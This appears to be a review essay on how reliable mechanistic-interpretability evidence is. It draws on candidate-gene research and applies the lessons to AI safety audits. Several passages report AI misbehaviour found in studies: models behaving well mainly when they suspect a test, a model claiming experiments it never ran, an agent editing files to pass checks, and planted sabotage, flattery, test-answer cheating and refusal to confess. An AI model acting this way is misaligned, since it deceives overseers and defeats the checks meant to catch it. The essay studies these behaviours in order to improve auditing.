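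A failure to find a difference is convincing only if the tests could have found one. As a positive control, the team trained ten small transformers to copy from the prompt when it started with one cue, and to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer when it started with another. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the later attention heads impaired only copying, and ablating the later MLPs impaired only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different parts of the network.

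The same tests detected this difference in all six models. The average Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms when each kind of prompt uses its own, but they might miss two mechanisms that both work on every prompt. In the two-pathway network, a circuit with only A or only B would transfer perfectly to any input. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether the models contain several independent pathways. Their results are good evidence that rare words have no mechanism of their own, but weaker evidence that there is only one mechanism for copying.

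Mahale argues that the circuits from the multiverse of the name task are not interchangeable, because they succeed and fail on different prompts. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they will still both be right or both be wrong on 82% of prompts, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Mahale's circuits agreed in this way on 60.3% of prompts, and chance would give about 59.7%, so kappa is 0.015.

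Bayat Makou and colleagues also found low kappas, so the two studies differ less in their kappas than in their conclusions. Kappa was 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands and close to zero for circuits from the same band. It is odd that circuits from the same band would agree less, but they came from separate draws with different test prompts. The comparison may have matched up unrelated prompts, which would make kappa zero regardless of how the circuits behave.

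| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Copying a sequence | Choosing the right name |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Word frequency and draw of prompts | Seven kinds of analysis choice |
| How they found circuits | ACDC | Six gradient-based scores |
| Number of circuits | 75 | 7,561, of which 3,218 were distinct |
| Jaccard index | Averages of 0.37 to 0.79 | Median of 0.04 |
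| Accuracy of circuits | 80–97% in the four larger models | About 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Kappa | About 0 to 0.27 | 0.015 |

Part of the difference comes from the quality of the circuits. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and at the least accurate sizes, circuits picked the right one of two names about 51% of the time, roughly chance. Two circuits that pick names at random will agree only by chance, whatever mechanism the model uses. But circuit quality cannot be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%.

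When circuits are accurate, kappa mostly measures whether they fail on the same prompts. GPT-2 small almost always chooses the right name, so nearly every error a circuit makes is a failure to reproduce the model. Suppose two circuits are each 90% accurate, their logit differences are normally distributed, and they share half of the variation from prompt to prompt. Their kappa would be only about 0.25. Under the same assumptions, a kappa of 0.03 would mean that they share about a tenth of the variation. Mahale's circuits do respond very differently to individual prompts, but they could still reach most of their right answers in the same way.

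The choice of method also affects the quality of the circuits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used a gradient-based score to build circuits of the same size as ACDC's, the circuits recovered only 2–15% of the four larger models' accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. Mahale used only gradient-based scores and also varied the ablation type and the metric, so some of those circuits are answers to different questions.

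The tasks also differ. Copying relies on a well-understood mechanism, in which some heads attend to the previous token and others use that information to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Choosing names may involve more than one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues, who found that different templates for the name task led to systematically different circuits in GPT-2 small.

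Circuit quality, which depends partly on the method, probably explains more of the disagreement than the tasks do, but nobody has tested this directly. A test could keep only circuits that reproduce the model's answer on at least 95% of prompts, then compare their logit differences prompt by prompt instead of just counting right and wrong answers. Pythia-160m would suit this test because it is one of the five models in the copying study and Mahale plans to repeat the name study on it.

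### Stating the assumptions

Patching can establish that a circuit affects a behaviour, but calling it *the* mechanism requires further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers should state these openly, as economists do when they claim that one thing causes another. For activation patching, they list three:

- The circuit includes every pathway that contributes to the behaviour.
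- Patching does not activate a dormant pathway.
- The metric captures the behaviour of interest.

The name circuit fails the first of these in Wang and colleagues' own tests, where removing certain heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently. Makelov and colleagues showed how the second can fail.

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it, and to list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they ask authors to provide a test, estimate how much the conclusions depend on it, or say what finding would count against it. They also want authors to explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions were wrong.

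Someone who attributes a behaviour to one feature of a sparse autoencoder often assumes that the autoencoder has found the units the network itself uses. Lin and Liu describe how Leask and colleagues tested this assumption by training autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one, and features in the larger one could often be broken down into simpler ones. Lin and Liu suggest that, without a standard set of features, any rotation of the features would be an equally valid choice. That goes too far, because rotating the features would usually make them less sparse, and about two-thirds of the larger autoencoder's features did appear in the smaller one. But if a "deception" feature appears at only one size, it may reflect the researcher's choice of size more than the way the model works.

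Lin and Liu checked whether ten well-known papers stated such assumptions. None had a section dedicated to the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again found no dedicated section.

The larger audit is weaker evidence than it seems. Its coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they would probably have missed a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26. Only the audit of ten papers covered the main text, and one person coded it. Lin and Liu selected the papers deliberately instead of at random, so neither audit can be used to estimate how common the omission is across the field.

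Lin and Liu point out that the proposal does not depend on these counts. They also recognise that authors might respond with boilerplate, so they ask reviewers to look for testable assumptions. For the two-pathway network, a useful statement would be "We assume that no other pathway can produce this output", which anyone could test by removing the circuit and checking whether the output remains.

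## Publication, incentives and correction

A false finding does lasting harm only if researchers keep believing it. Whether they do depends on which results get published and cited, and whether anyone gains by checking them. Publication bias means that positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller measured this bias in 2011, using all 103 candidate gene-environment studies published in psychiatry from 2000 to 2009.

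### First reports and replications

Duncan and Keller separated first reports of an interaction from attempts to replicate one. They set aside 19 attempts they could not fairly compare with the original study, for example because the new study included only women and the original only men.

| | Studies | Significant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reports | 47 | 45 | 96% |
| Replication attempts | 37 | 10 | 27% |

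If none of the 47 new interactions were real, a 5% threshold would produce two or three positive results. Researchers would have had to run about 900 tests to get 45. Some of the missing tests may be unpublished studies, and others unreported analyses of the same data. Dick, Agrawal and colleagues think in *Candidate Gene–Environment Interaction Research* (2015) that authors are less likely to submit null results and editors less likely to accept them. Novel findings therefore look much stronger than they are, as Duncan said in the Medical Xpress article *Improvements are needed for accuracy in gene-by-environment interaction studies* (2011).

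Flexible analysis probably contributed too, because a team replicating an interaction has to use someone else's choice of outcome and measure of hardship.

Even a replication rate of 27% is probably too high. Of the 27 failed replications, 17 were published alongside other, independent results, compared with 2 of the 10 successful ones. This suggests that a failed replication was hard to publish by itself. The successful replications were also smaller, with a median of 154 participants against 377 for the failures. If the interactions were real, larger studies should have detected them more often. Spielmans concluded that the most reliable replications were the most likely to cast doubt on the original findings.

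### Why the literature kept growing

Geneticists had reason to doubt the candidate genes from the start, however plausible they seemed. The Hastings Center's *A Decade’s Worth of Gene-Environment Interaction Studies, in Hindsight* describes a 2014 article in which Duncan and two colleagues tried to update psychologists on what psychiatric geneticists already knew. According to that article, it was clear by the early 2000s that about 95% of findings on single candidate genes were false positives. Researchers went on to test whether the same genes interacted with the environment.

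Dick and colleagues describe how cheap genotyping, new funding and excitement over the first findings led researchers from many fields to add a gene to their existing studies. Most chose from a handful of "usual suspects" and often tested a single variant in each. Many early studies used one variant to represent the dopamine receptor gene *DRD2*, until geneticists discovered that the variant lies in a neighbouring gene. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment* counted 315 papers on gene-environment interactions between 2002 and early 2015. These papers covered just 34 candidate genes, and about 70% used samples that also appeared in other reports.

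Loose standards for replication protected the original claims. Across studies that followed up the 2003 result on the serotonin transporter, almost any adversity could count as stress, and the period covered varied from one month to a lifetime. Duncan and Keller's notes on individual studies show how a null result could look like partial support. One study found the expected interaction in women and the opposite one in men. Another found the expected interaction for sexual abuse but not for three other kinds of childhood adversity. *Gene × Environment Interactions at the Serotonin Transporter Locus* concluded that only a minority of studies had reported a replication comparable to the original finding.

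Abstracts and citations made the evidence look even more favourable. In *Citation bias and selective focus on positive findings in the literature*, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2016) examined 73 studies of whether the serotonin transporter gene and stress interact to influence depression. Only 24 studies were positive, yet 57 abstracts supported the interaction at least in part. Of the 38 negative studies, 22 had wholly or partly positive abstracts. Excluding the famous 2003 paper, positive studies averaged 104 citations from outside this group of studies, and negative studies averaged 56. The two coders agreed only moderately on which results were positive before they discussed their differences, so the exact counts are uncertain.

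Choosing a gene for its biology sometimes worked. Dick and colleagues point to a variant in *ADH1B*, one of the first candidates for alcoholism, and large genome-wide studies later confirmed the link. The gene makes an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, so its connection to alcoholism is much more direct than any between serotonin and depression.

### What geneticists changed

Geneticists developed genome-wide association studies (GWAS) as an alternative to candidate-gene studies before any journal restricted candidate-gene studies. The first GWAS, in 2005, had 96 cases and 50 controls, according to Huffman (2018) in *Examining the current standards for genetic discovery and replication*. Two years later the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a collaboration of many British research groups, published one with 14,000 cases and 3,000 shared controls.

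The consortium also set a threshold by reasoning about prior odds, as *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains. It assumed that one variant in 100,000 was associated with a given disease and that power was 50%, and it wanted ten true findings for every false one:

α = (0.5 × 1/100,000) / 10 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The study reported 21 associations, and virtually all of them have replicated. Geneticists later tightened the threshold to the current 5 × 10⁻⁸.

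In the same issue of *Nature*, *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies, 2007) defined replication. A replication should test the same variant, or one that people almost always inherit with it, against the same or a very similar trait. It should find an effect of similar size and in the same direction, in a sample large enough to distinguish that effect from no effect. The group gave the example of *DTNBP1*, a gene that several European studies had supposedly confirmed as a risk for schizophrenia, although each had reported a different risk allele. The group also asked authors to make their data available and to list every known replication attempt, including failures.

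Journal rules against weak candidate-gene papers came later. In *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies*, Hewitt (2011) announced that *Behavior Genetics* would usually require a new finding to have an adequately powered direct replication or to pass a genome-wide threshold that corrected for every test performed. The journal would also accept rigorous replications whatever their result, which gave researchers a reason to attempt them. GWAS had become commonplace by the time Barsh, Copenhaver and colleagues (2012) set out what *PLOS Genetics* expected of GWAS papers in *Guidelines for Genome-Wide Association Studies*.

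There is good evidence that the new methods produce more reliable findings. *LabWAS* tested 1,313 variants from the GWAS catalogue against laboratory results in patients' health records, such as blood sugar, and replicated 982 (75%). Most of the failures seemed to come from low statistical power. The comparison with Duncan and Keller's 27% is not quite fair, since blood sugar is easier to measure than depression or childhood hardship. The reforms also arrived together, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

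Huffman points out that some biobanks are now so large that no independent sample has the statistical power to replicate their findings, and suggests accepting other kinds of evidence until such a sample exists.

### What brain imaging adopted

Brain imaging researchers adopted some of these measures. Stricter corrections for multiple comparisons became more common, large projects began to share scans from thousands of people, and some teams now preregister their analyses or publish whole statistical maps.

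The evidence that these reforms worked is less direct than in genetics. Eklund and colleagues' tests suggest that studies that correct at the level of single voxels will produce fewer false positives, and the failed prediction about political ideology shows that holding back data can catch a false finding before anyone builds on it. Neither result measures how many published findings now replicate, as *LabWAS* did for genetics. The 70 teams who analysed the same gambling experiment still gave conflicting answers years after corrections had become standard.

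### How interpretability researchers publish

Interpretability findings can reach readers within days, often without peer review. Lan and colleagues credit online forums and Discord chat servers with many of the field's advances. The circuit for predicting variable names in Python documentation, one of those that failed Shi and colleagues' stricter tests, first appeared as a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

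Formal review may not catch such problems either, because reviewers often lack the time to run the code behind a paper. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025 (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026, *The Story is Not the Science*).

Interpretability researchers also keep returning to the same few subjects. GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing names appears in work by the team that discovered it and by Hanna, Shi, Chen, Mahale, Haklay and their colleagues. Because everyone studies exactly the same network, they can compare answers, an advantage that the candidate genes did not offer. The danger is that researchers judge a new method by whether it recovers the known circuit, which may be wrong.

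Lan and colleagues list cherry-picking, which includes showing a result only on favourable tasks or hand-picked examples, among the field's common pitfalls. They also say that negative results and replications are among the useful work that doesn't fit into papers and ends up scattered across chat servers and private messages. This is evidence of weak incentives to publish such work, but it does not measure publication bias. Nobody seems to have compared first reports of circuits with later tests of the same claims, as Duncan and Keller did for genes. The closest work is by Shi and colleagues, who tested four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. None passed all of their stricter tests, but those tests required more than the original papers had claimed.

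Outsiders cannot check some findings. Anthropic's study of emotion vectors used the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which only the company can access. Other researchers can look for similar vectors in open models, but failing to find them would be weak evidence about Claude.

For open models, though, correction can be fast. Two rival accounts of how small networks combine reorderings appeared in 2023 and 2024, and a third team reconciled them before the end of 2024. The serotonin transporter hypothesis had been around for 15 years before a preregistered study analyzed the original data from many groups. Lan and colleagues treat the rival accounts as a warning, since both had passed peer review. The accounts are also a good sign, because the second and third teams could study the same kind of network instead of arguing about differences between samples.

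Leading researchers also criticise their own field in public. Lan and colleagues cite a warning by Sharkey and colleagues that studies without extensive testing leave a lot of room for subjective interpretation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues reported that their own circuit for choosing names did badly on a worst-case test. However, candidate-gene research also had critics, and many researchers carried on despite them.

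### Rerunning thirty studies

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that checks interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. Its checklist covers whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the numbers can be reproduced, and whether the finding extends to new inputs or another model. The team tried it on ten replications of published work and ten open-ended investigations, all produced by an AI agent, and on ten code repositories by human researchers.

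Human experts went through the same checklist, and MechEvalAgent agreed with them more than 80% of the time. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 that they had missed. Versions that could not run the code agreed only about 45% of the time. The experts took 2.2 hours per output on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took under half an hour for the AI agent's work and about an hour for the human repositories.

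Some of the failures were serious. In one replication of the name circuit, the AI agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another study, removing the supposedly important circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. In a third, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it reran the analysis, because the original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. One of the human repositories lacked the code for two of its paper's evaluations.

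More than 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure. A missing software package or repeated code could be enough to fail an item, so a failure did not necessarily mean that a finding was wrong. The figure also does not describe the published literature, because an AI agent had produced two-thirds of the sample.

The 51 extra problems may include false alarms. MechEvalAgent checked each output three times and recorded a failure if any run did. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, independently of the others, 14% of sound items would be marked as failures. The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were three of the paper's authors, each output had only one reviewer, and they rated a single run. In early trials, the system sometimes justified a pass by editing the files it was checking, so the team restricted its access.

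A successful rerun is also weaker evidence than a replication on new data. Anyone who repeated the 2003 serotonin analysis on the same 847 people would have got the same answer. MechEvalAgent's checks on new inputs and models come closer to what the geneticists required, but the experts found some of these checks too shallow. For a large model, for example, MechEvalAgent might check only whether the early layers played a broadly similar role.

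### Review after publication

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms of a study at any time after it appears. Experts would turn the practices that prove useful into guidelines. The platform would also record which claims depend on which experiments, so that a failed experiment would cast doubt on every claim that depends on it. This record would address a problem that de Vries and colleagues documented. Many people who cited the serotonin studies apparently never learned how many had failed.

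The proposal is a position paper, so there is no evidence yet that it works. The paper acknowledges that the platform needs active users and warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A bigger weakness is that the platform could not make anyone take part. *Behavior Genetics* could refuse to publish an unreplicated finding, but an interpretability researcher who ignores criticism on a forum can still publish elsewhere. The plan would be stronger if conferences or funders gave credit for replications or required authors to answer serious objections.

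Another approach is to have a dedicated group do replications. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, which aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place. Such a group has less reason than the original researchers to want a positive result. It could do the most good by choosing studies before knowing whether they will replicate, and by publishing every result.

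### When AI agents do the research

AI agents can now carry out whole interpretability studies. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, checks the results and revises its work. They gave it the main claims of 16 recent papers, without the papers or their code, and had it design its own experiments. Human experts scored how soundly it used data, designed experiments, ran them and analysed the results. Its average scores in these areas ranged from 83% to 92%, well ahead of two other AI systems, but it scored only 67% on safety topics. The scores measure how well it did the research, not how many of the 16 claims held up.

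The Mechanist system studied questions in which a person holds a false belief, such as "James believes the final is in Los Angeles". In a Pythia model, ablating one attention head reduced accuracy at reporting the person's belief from 86% to 34%. Ablating three others reduced accuracy at giving the real answer from 78% to 21%, while accuracy at reporting the belief rose to 100%. Ablating random heads had little effect, and the system found similar heads in another family of models. These controls are better than those in many studies done by people.

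Wang, Fang and colleagues call the result a "mechanism theory of belief", but a simpler account might fit these numbers equally well. The first head may copy the answer given in the prompt, while the other three favour the answer the model learned in training. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by putting a false answer in the prompt without attributing it to anybody. If the same heads matter just as much, they have no special connection with belief.

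Mechanist's design also risks letting false hypotheses through. When a result fails verification, the system revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tries again until a result passes or the budget runs out. If a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing each time, ten independent attempts give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once. This automates the flexible analysis that Simmons and colleagues warned about. The verification step is meant to guard against this by testing whether a result survives a change of method, dataset or model.

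Whether agents multiply false findings or weed them out depends partly on how independent their checks are. Suppose that agents test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate:

| | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replication | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| One independent replication | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |
| One replication that repeats half of the false positives | 32 | 23.8 | 57% |

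The last row could arise if the agents that make and check a finding share a source of error, such as a weak null model or a published answer that both have memorised. Running more copies of the same agent would not fix this. The replication would be more independent with a different AI model, a different method and prompts from new templates. People can also look for errors that all the agents miss, and Wang, Fang and colleagues recommend keeping humans involved as a safeguard.

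Agents have an advantage over the researchers who produced the candidate-gene literature, because they can record everything they try. Duncan and Keller could only guess how many null results had gone unpublished alongside the 45 positive first reports, because nobody had kept a record. Mechanist saves its proposals, experimental plans, results and revisions in files as it works. If journals and conferences required those files with every submission, readers could see how many hypotheses the system had tried before one passed.

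## What a safety claim requires of circuit evidence

A record of everything an agent tried would help readers judge a circuit, but how much evidence a circuit needs depends on what people will use it for. A finding about a model's internal mechanisms can support at least four kinds of safety claim:

| Claim | What would make it false | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| This mechanism produces the behaviour | Something else produces it in normal operation | Engineers repair or watch the wrong part |
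| Removing this mechanism removes the behaviour | The behaviour persists on some inputs, or returns | A company releases a model it wrongly believes it has repaired |
| No mechanism for the behaviour exists | One such mechanism, anywhere in the network | A company releases a dangerous model and drops other safeguards |
| A monitor reading this mechanism will catch the behaviour in use | The behaviour occurs while the monitor stays silent | Harm goes unnoticed, and people who trust the monitor stop checking |

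Evidence for one claim may not support another. A mechanism can produce a behaviour even though removing it changes nothing, because a backup takes over. Removing a part can also stop a behaviour that the part never produced, for example by damaging the model so badly that it can't write a coherent lie.

The claim that removing a circuit stops a misbehaviour is the easiest to test, because researchers can remove the circuit and watch what the model does. If the repaired model never misbehaves on 300 prompts of the kind that used to provoke it, its rate of misbehaviour on such prompts is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 cases of misbehaviour in a million such prompts, and other kinds of prompt may still provoke it.

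A monitor can detect a behaviour from a signal that doesn't cause it, just as a smoke detector detects fire from smoke. But the signal has to accompany the behaviour even in untested situations, and false alarms have to be few enough for people to check, which is hard to achieve when the behaviour is rare.

### Claims of absence

Most of the errors in candidate-gene research were false positives, and geneticists fixed them largely by demanding stronger evidence before accepting a finding. The same strictness is dangerous when the claim is that a model lacks a harmful circuit, because it makes a real circuit easier to miss. A miss could put a dangerous model into use, which is much worse than the afternoon someone would spend checking a false positive.

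Suppose a developer searches 50,000 sparse autoencoder features for any that respond more strongly when a model lies. One such feature exists, and its true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. With a threshold of p < 0.05, the search has an 80% chance of finding it but also flags about 2,500 irrelevant features. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.000001, which removes nearly all the false alarms but also cuts the chance of finding the real feature to about 2%.

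Searching in two stages avoids most of this trade-off. The developer keeps every feature that passes p < 0.05, then retests those at p < 0.01 on a new set of prompts three times as large. About 25 irrelevant features survive, few enough for a person to examine, and the chance of finding the real one is still 79%. But no threshold helps if the model never lies on the test prompts, or if the autoencoder has no feature for lying. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

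Behavioural tests can also miss rare harms. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has only a 10% chance of catching it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, considers whether a model could deliberately misbehave rarely enough to escape testing. Researchers told Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action 1% of the time. It never did so in 4,000 attempts unless the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a procedure for generating one. This offers some reassurance that the model can't deliberately keep a behaviour rare, but a harmful behaviour can also be rare because its trigger is rare. Internal evidence might reveal the mechanism behind such a behaviour even if testers never trigger it.

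### How Anthropic has used internal evidence

Anthropic has published several safety assessments that draw on the internal activity of its models. An early example concerns evaluation awareness, which is when a model treats a situation as a test. A model that behaves well only when it treats a situation as a test could behave badly in real use.

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 scenarios in which the model could misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. The model behaved well in all of them, but in more than 80% it also wrote that the scenario looked like a test. The team picked 14 directions in the model's activity that seemed related to tests or fiction. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and each of the other four was the difference between the model's activity on two contrasting prompts. The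 team then suppressed each direction while the model worked through the scenarios.

Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention testing less often. For some directions, misconduct also rose from zero to as much as 8–9% of scenarios. As a control, the team suppressed ten random features at the same strength, which reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misconduct. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. It also noted that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios with nothing suppressed.

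The random features are a valuable control, because any strong disturbance might have caused misconduct. They are a weaker control for the four contrast directions, because the team did not match the strengths of the two interventions. The team also tuned the intervention's strength to get the largest effect possible without garbling the output. The effect varied by scenario. Misconduct rose to a few percent (one or a few cases out of 50) in a test of research sabotage and stayed at zero in a test of financial crime.

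Anthropic acknowledges that suppression may have impaired the model's reasoning, or that the directions may mix awareness of tests with good conduct. In an earlier version of the model, natural variation in four of the features only weakly predicted misconduct. Like the experiments with emotion vectors, the suppression experiment shows that the directions can affect conduct but gives little evidence of how much they normally do.

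Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer tool that produces sentences instead of features. One copy of a model learns to describe an internal state in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude was aware of being tested, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and under 1% in real conversations.

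Nobody can check these percentages against the truth, because nobody can observe what the model "believes". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead checked that the measure changes as expected. For instance, it fell when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. They also edited a description that suggested the model planned to end a couplet on "rabbit". They changed it to suggest "mouse" and converted it back into activity, which changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

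The descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as phrases that never appeared in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. Their checks support the comparison between tests and real use more strongly than the exact percentages. A description that mentions a "constructed scenario" may reflect the prompt's artificial style without identifying anything that affects what the model does.

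The same caution applies to two inferences that Anthropic published in June 2026. The first was that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions while its internal activity indicated awareness that they were transgressive. The second was that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Tests and real conversations also differ in wording, so even a network with random weights might separate them.

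The September 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1 comes closest to a claim of absence. An AI investigator used the same description tool on transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, and looked for internal states that differed from what the model had written. In one coding session, the model wrote that its new strategy had won decisively in test runs, but it had run no tests. The tool's description of the model's activity at that point included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". After people reviewed this and other patterns, Anthropic concluded that none indicated a significant misalignment concern.

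That conclusion depends on how well the search detects problems, and the account of the search gives no detection rate. The investigator would not have seen a problem that monitoring failed to flag. All the internal activity came from an early version of the model, which was then trained further. Anthropic also ran thousands of behavioural tests, so it did not rely on this search alone, and it warns that a sufficiently clever model might fool its assessments.

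### Planting something to find

A developer can measure how often a search misses a mechanism by running a positive control, a test on a system known to contain that mechanism. In the usual version, called an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team looks for it without knowing what it is.

In an early auditing game, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. AI agents played the same game in 2025, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, which may be too high because the developers had also used that game while building the agent. Another agent uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours planted in other models, although a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

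Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of transcripts, many showing milder misbehaviour, obscured it.

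The benign models are important to this design because an auditor who called every model a saboteur would have a perfect detection rate, and only models with nothing planted in them can reveal the false positives. However, the audit examined behaviour, so we can infer little from its success about searches of a model's internals.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of search on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total, by combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as successful if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

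| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up many chats in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

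The most effective tools did not read or change the model's internal activity. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, tools that did so raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. On one model biased against AI regulation, they raised the investigator's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, but with each of three other tools it succeeded in 14 or 15.

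A search can fail even when the tool finds relevant features. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test answers into the program. The autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The detection rate therefore depends on both the tool and the investigator, and a better investigator might detect more with the same features.

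Anthropic tested its description tool on a model whose dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, came from a hidden motive. Investigators who had the tool but not the model's training data identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts. Investigators without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The tool greatly improved the success rate, but investigators using it still missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts.

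All these games score the investigator on identifying a behaviour or motive, not on tracing the circuit behind it.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose investigators find all 20 planted mechanisms. Their sensitivity, s, is the probability that they find a mechanism when one is present. If the 20 tests are independent, the probability of finding all 20 is s²⁰, which is below 5% whenever s is below 0.861. The investigators can therefore say with 95% confidence that their sensitivity is above about 86%.

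They then search a new model, which they think has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous mechanism, and find nothing. If they never raise a false alarm on a sound model, Bayes' rule gives:

chance it is there after a clean result = prior × (1 − s) / (prior × (1 − s) + 1 − prior)

With a prior of 0.1 and s = 0.86, this is 0.014 / 0.914, or about 1.5%. Lower sensitivities make a clean result much less informative:

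| Source of the sensitivity figure | Sensitivity | Chance the mechanism is there |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 found (lower bound) | 86% | 1.5% |
| Best tool on the 56 models | 58% | 4.5% |
| 3 of 3 saboteurs found (lower bound) | 37% | 6.5% |
| Average across tools on the hardest of the 56 models | 22% | 8.0% |
| Hidden motive, with the description tool | 15% | 8.6% |

A search with a sensitivity of 15% barely changes the original 10%. The figures from the 56 models are only illustrative, because the investigators always made ten guesses and so could never report that a model was clean. All 56 models also had planted behaviours, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms.

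Repeating a search helps if its failures are unrelated. Ten independent runs, each with a sensitivity of 22%, would find the mechanism at least once about 92% of the time. But if the investigator never thinks to ask about the behaviour, ten runs will probably miss the mechanism, as one would.

The calculation also assumes that natural mechanisms are no harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, Minder and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow thing changes a small, readable part of its internal activity. A tendency that develops gradually over the whole of training may be more spread out. Second, the success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. It averaged 51.3% for models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% for those that learned from example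 conversations and had the stronger training. If two artificial methods differ this much, there is little reason to expect natural training to match either.

Natural flaws could also be easier to find than planted ones. The 56 models were specifically trained not to confess, while a flaw that arises by accident might be obvious in ordinary conversation. Still, it makes sense for a safety claim to allow for natural flaws being harder to find. If investigators find natural mechanisms half as often as planted ones, a sensitivity of 86% becomes 43%, and the chance that the mechanism is present despite a clean result rises from 1.5% to 6%.

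The variety of the planted mechanisms matters as well as their number. Twenty mechanisms planted by one training method are likely to be similar, like a thousand prompts from one template, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence about mechanisms that arose in other ways.

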